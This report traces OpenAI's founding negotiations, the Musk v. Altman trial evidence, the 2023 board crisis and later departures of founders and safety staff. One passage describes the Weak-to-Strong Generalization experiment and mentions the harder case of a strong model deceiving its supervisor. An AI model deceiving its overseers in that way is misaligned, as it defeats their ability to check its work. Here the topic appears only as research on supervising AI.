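| How much time will Musk spend? | They did not know whether he meant one hour a week or ten |
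| What will he do? | They could manage the software but wanted his help with hardware |
| How should time relate to control? | They would accept more of both or less of both, but not less time with more control |
| How are the shares split? | Brockman leaned towards equal shares, and noted that Sutskever had given up millions at Google |
| How much should they raise? | Much more than $100 million, because the data centre alone might cost that |

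Zilis called the second point "*The* non-negotiable". She thought the two would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

Musk had also stopped paying. In another August exchange on Field's list, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, told Musk he had held off on the usual $5 million for OpenAI and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. OpenAI later said that Reid Hoffman filled the gap so it could pay salaries. Because Musk was bargaining with people whose payroll depended on him, the pause also put pressure on them, though donors are entitled to pause their gifts when they doubt a plan.

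Brockman testified about a meeting from about this time. Musk had given the researchers Tesla cars, which Brockman thought was meant to make them feel indebted, and Sutskever, an amateur artist, had painted a picture of a Tesla in return. Brockman and Sutskever proposed sharing control. According to the trial report *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*, Musk thought for several minutes, refused, stormed round the table and left with the painting, saying he would cut off the nonprofit's funding until they quit. This is a defendant's account of a private meeting, but it is consistent with the withheld payment.

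### The share table and the board

Musk apparently began by demanding much more than the documents show. According to CTV News, Altman told the jury that "an early number" was 90 percent of the equity, and that Musk later lowered his demand but always wanted a majority. By 4 September, Brockman had told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent.

That month Birchall sent Musk a tidied version of a share table that he said Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, leaving a little under 16 percent for everyone else, including the employees. Each of the three would have held about a fifth as much as Musk, well below the equal split Brockman had first wanted but above the tenth or so that Zilis had discussed with them. When Brockman sent Musk a share table for approval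 the same month, Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here."

The board mattered more than the shares because the directors would make the decisions. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have produced a tie if the other three voted together. On 13 September Musk asked for four seats. He wrote that with four of seven he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, and probably to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with.

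However, Musk also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors on a board of seven could block a new member. If his four appointees had voted as he wished, Musk could have kept the board at seven and his majority intact for as long as he liked. He wrote the email after midnight and called himself "super tired", so the flaw may not have been deliberate, and lawyers might have fixed it. Still, he had read Zilis's summary two weeks earlier and knew that the others wanted a guarantee, not just the expectation his plan offered.

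Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job but eventually said that "people needed to know he was in charge" (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Even so, on 15 September Birchall followed Musk's instructions and registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The founders called it a "B-corp".

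According to notes of a call that month, Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a B-corp or an ordinary company, and he thought the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complains that Musk's lawyers quoted only the philanthropic part. The complaint is fair, because the rest of the sentence changes its meaning. The 2026 court order on FindLaw states that Musk insisted throughout on a philanthropic endeavor, which is accurate but incomplete, because he did not insist on a pure charity.

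### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman had been close to making a final commitment the day before. Now they wrote that they had made a mistake, and that they had kept quiet about their concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They were willing to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, to work with Musk. But they objected that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive although he said he hated the job. Musk had apparently responded to earlier doubts by saying that their greatest power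 was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

They also told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial return in two or three years guide their decisions, and for failing to press the question of control because their shares seemed good enough.

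Musk replied nine minutes later. He called the letter "the final straw" and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He had already been withholding his quarterly payment since August. Within the hour he added that the earlier terms were no longer on the table.

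Altman answered the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But he privately told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, that their messages had seemed childish at times, and that he needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Brockman and Sutskever believed a serious effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman, whose forecast proved more accurate, saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

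### Two views of control

Musk testified that "initial control would make sense" for the person who supplied nearly all of a for-profit company's funding, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. Safety was another argument for giving him control, since investors who wanted a quick profit might push the company to misuse its technology, and a founder with a majority could stop them. In an opening statement covered by Michigan Public (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the planned company to a museum store, which earns money to support the museum. By that comparison, someone had to keep the company from taking over the nonprofit it was meant to support, and Musk had been warning about AI since before most investors had thought about it.

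Later events give this some support. Without Musk's money, the lab came to depend on Microsoft, and in 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" it. Notes from an October 2020 meeting at Microsoft record a discussion of "effectively owning" something, which the court presumed was OpenAI.

Musk told the jury that his control would have faded in any case as new shareholders joined. He testified that his stake in Tesla had fallen from a majority to about 15 percent (PBS and Newsday, 2026). But he still ran Tesla, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

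Brockman and Sutskever saw the control itself as the danger. Shareholders can usually replace a bad head of an ordinary company, and customers can go elsewhere. But if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, nobody might be able to take that control away, so good intentions at the start were not enough. They could not be sure what Musk would want in ten years, or who would succeed him. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Musk surprised them when they asked about succession by talking about his children controlling AGI, and he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman testified in court, "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control."

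The argument against Musk's terms is stronger, mainly because of his own rule for adding directors. If his control was meant to be temporary, he could have agreed to an end date and given up little. But the same argument counts against giving such power to anyone, including Altman, and the September letter shows that its writers knew this.

### Brockman's notes

During the negotiation, Brockman kept private notes that Musk's side calls a diary. They became some of the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. According to the court order, he wrote in September 2017, "This is the only chance we have to get out ...", and a little later, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

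The entries from November look worse, because by then both Altman and Brockman had told Musk they were happy to stay with the nonprofit. After talking to Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman recorded that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", since if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

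OpenAI reads these lines differently. It says that in early October Zilis had passed on what Musk meant by a commitment. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit their colleagues if they left. The two never accepted, and on OpenAI's reading Brockman was explaining why he could not honestly agree to the terms. Brockman testified that the line about stealing was about whether to remove Musk from the board, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. They decided against it, and the same notes record that Sutskever thought removing him would be morally wrong.

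The longer extracts that OpenAI published mostly support its reading of those two lines. They also show that Brockman planned to say instead that the two had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went, which was true but incomplete. OpenAI's explanation accounts less well for another line, in which Brockman predicted that if they created a for-profit without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The judge thought the notes "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", according to The Next Web, and let the case go to trial.

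There is little evidence of a promise. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Zilis conceded under cross-examination that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid creating a for-profit subsidiary. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk only that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". The founders seem to have let Musk believe they were more attached to the nonprofit than they were, without ever promising to keep it. As for the billion dollars, Brockman plainly cared about getting rich, which was partly acknowledged in the September letter, but he could also have been sincere about AGI.

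Brockman's notes from the November meeting are also relevant to the 2015 pledge, because they record Musk's complaints about fundraising. Musk said he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash, and that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office. "There are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed," he said. His percentage looks a little high, since the court's figures and the tax returns together suggest about 60 percent for 2016 and 2017. But his complaint about the other donors is consistent with the lack of documented payments from several of those named at the launch. He thought the founders had no hope of raising $10 billion as a charity, and told them that donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills".

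### Recruiting for Tesla

In early 2017, OpenAI says, Musk asked for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and another researcher, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it. Musk had offered on OpenAI's launch day in 2015 to help the lab recruit, but in June 2017 he hired Karpathy, one of its nine technical founders, as director of Tesla Vision. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," he wrote in an email on Field's list, but he thought the move was necessary.

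Musk was still OpenAI's co-chair and had a duty to act in its interests. That October he told a Neuralink co-founder that he had "no problem" with pitching Neuralink jobs to OpenAI's staff. When OpenAI's lawyer raised this at the trial, Musk replied that "it's a free world", as Bloomberg Government reported. Karpathy was indeed free to work where he liked, but Musk had learned about the lab's people as its director and donor, and his reply doesn't address that objection.

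Musk also proposed hiring Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to lead AI research at Tesla, giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board, or making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla*. Zilis testified that the board seat idea dated to around late 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

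Meanwhile, in January 2018, the others considered raising money through an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk initially agreed to try to raise $10 billion this way. Altman warned him on 21 January that the safety team had many concerns. Ten days later Musk rejected the idea because he thought it would make the lab lose credibility, and said that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

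Musk asked Karpathy for advice the same day. Karpathy replied that DeepMind might already be spending half a billion dollars a year, and that OpenAI could not compete while "burning cash". He said that turning OpenAI into a company would attract investors, but that building a product would distract from research and the investors might push in the wrong directions. He thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla's cars drive themselves, Tesla would sell many more cars, and the profits would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the reply to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right".

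In its December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that joining Tesla would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget. But Karpathy was by then a Tesla employee, and he assumed full self-driving would arrive in two to three years, which it did not. Sutskever and Brockman had also objected in September that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns conflicted with OpenAI's mission. By OpenAI's account, its team did not want to work at Tesla.

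### Musk's resignation

Musk told the other founders on a video call in February 2018 that he was leaving the board. In texts apparently sent just afterwards, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing. "Close and friendly," he replied, but "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla. He expected more to follow without active recruiting. Zilis thought there was some chance of getting Sutskever, who had been "visibly devastated" after the call.

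On 20 February Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting. According to OpenAI, he supported their effort to raise billions of dollars but thought only Tesla could raise that much. He neglected the paperwork, and five weeks later Zilis had to remind him that he was still technically a director. Altman testified, OPB reported, that the departure improved the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach. But Sutskever seems to have taken it badly. Zilis called the outcome a "weird halfway breakup", which fits, since Musk kept paying the lab's rent until September 2020.

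### The capped-profit company

With Musk gone, Altman designed a company that could take investment without giving one person control. In March 2018 he was talking to four or five large companies about limiting returns to 50 times the investment. On 31 August he sent Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP, with a warning that investors would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Altman planned to take no equity. OpenAI announced the company on 11 March 2019, after a first investment round led by Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures.

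The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, as its general partner. Investors and employees became limited partners, entitled to part of the profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

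The company also solved a hiring problem. In January 2018 Brockman had told Musk that the lab was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. OpenAI could now offer researchers a share in their own work instead of stock in Y Combinator's start-ups. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about eight times what the nonprofit had raised from all its donors, in return for a right to profits of up to $20 billion.

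In exchange, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the company, according to the court order. It kept control of the company, its educational programmes, some policy work and its claim on profits above the caps. That claim was remote because the caps totalled "north of $250 billion". Musk told the court that the company had taken "the super majority of the value of the nonprofit", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). OpenAI can answer that the value grew enormously after the transfer, and that by January 2026 the nonprofit owned a stake worth about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what its donors had given.

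Musk knew about the company before the public did. He did not reply to the term sheet, but he considered investing and called himself "supportive in spirit", according to evidence put to Zilis. He also received a draft of the March announcement, which included the 100-fold cap and mentioned that the company employed most of the staff. He is recorded as asking only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. The court found no evidence that Altman told him about the total size of the caps or the transfer of nearly all the assets.

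In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk's resignation, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to bring talent together so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

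Scott was guessing about a plan that preceded OpenAI LP, but he had no side in the founders' quarrel, and his description fits the sequence of events well. Donors paid the salaries used to recruit the team, and the company then took over the team and its work. Some of the largest donors knew about this and went along with it. Hoffman invested in the company and sat on the nonprofit's board. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had recommended the $30 million grant, also sat on the board. There is no similar evidence that Gabe Newell, who gave $20 million in the year the founders designed the company, knew. Scott's employer became the company's largest investor sixteen months after he raised his doubt.

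## The founders and the safety conflicts of 2023 and after

OpenAI LP gave its investors a share of the profits but left the nonprofit's directors in charge. The directors used that power to dismiss Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but he was reinstated five days later.

The board consisted of three founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, whom Karnofsky had endorsed as his successor. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever joined these three in voting Altman out against the will of Brockman, the chairman, who resigned immediately. Open Philanthropy's grant had brought Karnofsky onto the board and indirectly led to Toner's seat, so without the grant Sutskever might have been one vote short of a majority.

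### Sutskever's document

Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the session. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened in 2023 after several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever could not remember who they were, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board that year.

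Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence about Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but the deposition suggests a less methodical process. Sutskever had talked to the three outside directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled 52 pages of screenshots with commentary. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

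Sutskever sent the document only to those three directors, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. The two men had written the "Honest Thoughts" letter to Musk and Altman together six years earlier.

Most or all of the screenshots in the document came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did little to check what she told him. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim Murati had heard from another executive. He also wrote that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, but never asked Brockman about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the document, he said it had not occurred to him. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand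 knowledge.

Some of the complaints also concerned Sutskever's own position. One section accused Altman of setting Jakub Pachocki, who had helped lead the Dota project, against Sutskever by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Murati herself testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Her testimony makes the central charge stronger than the way Sutskever assembled it would suggest.

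### Honesty, management and safety

The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. In video testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner said there was no single cause, but a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for two days, wrote at the time that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

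Lawyers from WilmerHale, who investigated for the new board, reached a similar conclusion. In a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind either finding.

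Sutskever's document mentions safety in a section about lying. The issue was whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati the view of Jason Kwon, another executive, on this. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Toner made a broader accusation on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

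So the directors' stated reason was dishonesty, and safety mainly explains why they took it so seriously. Part-time directors who must decide whether a powerful system is safe depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them. Sutskever made this connection in court. WIRED reported him saying that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Reuters understood the goal to include safe AGI.

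Altman disputed the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. But Taylor could speak only about Altman's dealings with the later board, and Altman had good reason to be careful with that board.

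### Five days in November

Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, the other research leader from the Dota project, resigned that evening. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied the screenshots, and Zaremba, Radford and Sutskever were among the first dozen.

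Ilya Sutskever said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He has since said that he supported Altman's return to try to save the company, not because he had changed his mind about Altman. In May 2026 he testified that he believed "the company would be destroyed" otherwise, and called his support a "Hail Mary", according to Observer.

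The deposition supports this explanation. During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". He also denied worrying about his shares, though his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth.

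Toner's remark sounded outrageous to many employees, but it follows from the founders' decision to set up OpenAI as a charity. A charity has to serve its purpose, and its own survival matters only as far as it helps. Many employees also had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Employees could see which colleagues had signed the letter, which must have put pressure on the rest. The letter therefore shows how much the staff wanted OpenAI to continue under Altman, but very little about whether he had been honest with the board.

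That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other, though press reports at the time said OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks continued only "extremely briefly" after the call. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

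In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to Toner's connection to the Amodei family through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky. The lawyer also raised an article Toner had published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and thought "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. The connection is real, but it doesn't show that Toner voted to remove Altman in order to help Anthropic. Sutskever had approached her first with his concerns, and he opposed the merger.

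Microsoft had no seat on the board but had considerable influence over the outcome. According to Dworetzky and Harris, Satya Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI. But he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the new board and rejected at least two. He called Altman's dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever partly agreed, saying the directors had rushed the process, lacked experience and received poor legal advice.

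Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. According to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*, Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped to keep working with him. Sutskever left the company the following May.

### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

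Leike had helped devise the method of learning rewards from human choices. People can compare two backflips this way, but they may not be able to tell which of two very long computer programs contains a hidden flaw. The team planned to solve this by building an AI researcher of roughly human ability and having many copies of it work on the problem, but people would still need some way to trust that researcher.

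In December 2023 the team published an experiment on this, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Since nobody has a superhuman AI to practise on, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured success as follows:

share of gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak)

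Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model gets 90 percent when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 80 percent when it learns from the weak model's answers, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. When GPT-4 learned standard language tasks from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers. It did far worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task most like the one OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The results were promising, but a strong model that copies its supervisor's mistakes is a much easier problem than one that tries to deceive its supervisor.

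OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left first, and Leike resigned within hours. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and that his team had recently been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". He soon joined Anthropic.

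About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20 percent, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. The promise was also vague. It could have meant a fifth of the machines throughout the four years, or a total to be used over that period, perhaps mostly at the end. Either way, it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety research would have received a shrinking share of the total as the lab grew. If a lab's capacity doubles every year, a fifth of this year's machines is only a twentieth of what it has two years later.

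Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer answer describing OpenAI's work on safe deployment and arguing for careful testing at every step, but they did not explain what had happened to the computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members through its research groups, and put Schulman in charge of alignment research. He was a reasonable choice, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he left the company less than three months later.

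Sutskever has criticised OpenAI less than Leike did. In court he called Superalignment's work the most important at the company "for the long term". But when Molo asked him in the deposition why he had left, he said only that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.

### Did half of the safety researchers leave?

The claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. If his numbers are accurate, that is a fall of 47 percent. He described people giving up individually, not an organised protest.

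Kokotajlo's estimate that half had left covered only people concerned mainly with the risks of future, more powerful systems, not all of OpenAI's safety staff. The company employed many others to stop its existing products from giving dangerous or abusive answers, and its safety systems group alone had more than 80 people in November 2024. Kokotajlo was also a critic who had already left the company. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no count of its own, which would have been the easiest way to correct him.

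The narrower claim is probably about right, and the group he described kept losing people. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in July 2026, and that the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Such a merger can give safety researchers more influence over new models, but it can also leave nobody senior whose only job is to object. OpenAI had tried spreading its safety researchers through other groups in 2024, and several left soon afterwards.

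### Where the eleven founders went

Less is known about the current work of Blackwell, Cheung and Vagata, so the table gives their last known positions.

| Founder | Role at the start | Left OpenAI | Went to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-chair | Out for five days in 2023 | Returned | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair | 2018 | Tesla and SpaceX; founded xAI in 2023 | Head of Tesla and of SpaceX, which owns xAI |
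| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer | Out for five days in 2023 | Returned | President of OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director | 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Its chief executive |
| Trevor Blackwell | Engineer | 2017 | His own projects | Independent, at last report |
| Vicki Cheung | Engineer | About 2017 | Lyft | Co-founder of the software start-up Gantry, at last report |
| Andrej Karpathy | Researcher | 2017, and again in 2024 | Tesla; later Eureka Labs | Researcher at Anthropic |
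| Durk Kingma | Researcher | 2018 | Google | Researcher at Anthropic, which he joined in 2024 |
| John Schulman | Researcher | 2024 | Anthropic | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab |
| Pamela Vagata | Engineer | 2016 | Stripe | Partner at the investment firm Pebblebed, at last report |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Researcher | Has not left | OpenAI Foundation | Leads its AI resilience programme |

Only three of the eleven still work for OpenAI or its foundation. Altman remains chief executive, but Brockman runs much of the company from day to day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). Zaremba works for the foundation, the charity that controls the company. His programme is meant to help society withstand the effects of more capable AI, and Heath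 (2026) describes it as a $25 billion bet in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*.

The founders' departures are weaker evidence of a safety conflict than Leike's. Five of the nine technical founders left before OpenAI released GPT-2. Schulman said in August 2024 that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, but added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment work. He left Anthropic after about six months and joined Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. The company released its first large model, Inkling, in July 2026 and lets anyone download it.

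Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023, left again a year later and founded Eureka Labs, an education company. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to set up a team that uses its Claude models to speed up the training of new ones, according to *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on his denial that he had already resigned from Anthropic. Because this research is meant to make AI more powerful, his choice of Anthropic does not by itself show that he favors caution.

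Sutskever's company is the clearest attempt to start again on the original principles. He founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they promised to work only on safe superintelligence, "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but they did not make the company a nonprofit. Investors have put in more than $3 billion and valued it at $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to a partnership that would increase the company's computing power about tenfold, with a planned investment of $5 billion. Sutskever's view of hardware had not changed since 2017, and he told the judge in May 2026, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Investors who put in that much money will presumably want a return eventually, even if they have agreed to wait.

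In March 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He also returned to the field that month by incorporating xAI to build such a system. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status in 2024. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. The critics worked for competitors, but the omission was easy to verify, and xAI published a report the next month.

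### Thirty billion dollars and seven billion

Brockman told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not personally invested any money in the company, according to Newsday (2026). A week later, Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time, so the two men owned roughly 3.5 percent and 0.8 percent of it.

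Sutskever had turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google. That would have come to about $50 million over his eight and a half years at OpenAI, and his OpenAI shares were worth around 140 times as much. The multiple would be lower if Google had paid him partly in stock, because its shares rose a great deal in those years. Brockman's stake was worth about 225 times the total that donors gave the nonprofit.

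These fortunes don't show that the founders were insincere in 2015. Nobody could have known then that the nonprofit would create a company with shares. They took a real pay cut to work for a cause, though they also received some YC stock. But by the autumn of 2017 Brockman was asking himself what would take him to $1 billion, and from then on he and Sutskever helped design a company that could make them very rich. Their early sacrifice is therefore poor evidence of their motives in the later negotiations.

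The rewards also went to those who stayed, regardless of what they had given up to join. Blackwell, Cheung, Karpathy, Kingma and Vagata left before OpenAI had any shares, so they presumably received none for their work as founders. A researcher who joined after March 2019, when the lab could offer a stake in its profits, may have made far more than any of them. People thinking of joining another nonprofit lab for less than they could earn elsewhere should ask in advance who would get shares if it became a company, because the low pay of OpenAI's first employees did not entitle them to any.

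Molo pressed Brockman on why he had not given most of his fortune to the foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman answered that he had earned it through years of "blood, sweat, and tears". He also pointed out, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, that donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million, implying that the people who stayed had created most of the value. His argument has some merit, since $133 million in donations would not have produced a company worth $852 billion without their work, but they would have had no lab to stay at if donors had not funded it. OpenAI's employees hold about 25 percent of the company, almost as much as the foundation's 27 percent.

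Molo also questioned Brockman about $100,000 that he had not donated to the nonprofit, although OpenAI had named him as one of its original donors. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. He withdrew his support after an intense backlash, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

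Altman's only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator. He testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave employees equity of his own, worth "a multiple of that". The published tax returns don't show whether he made the gift. If his testimony is accurate, he paid for part of the recruiting himself.

### Founding beliefs and commercial pressure

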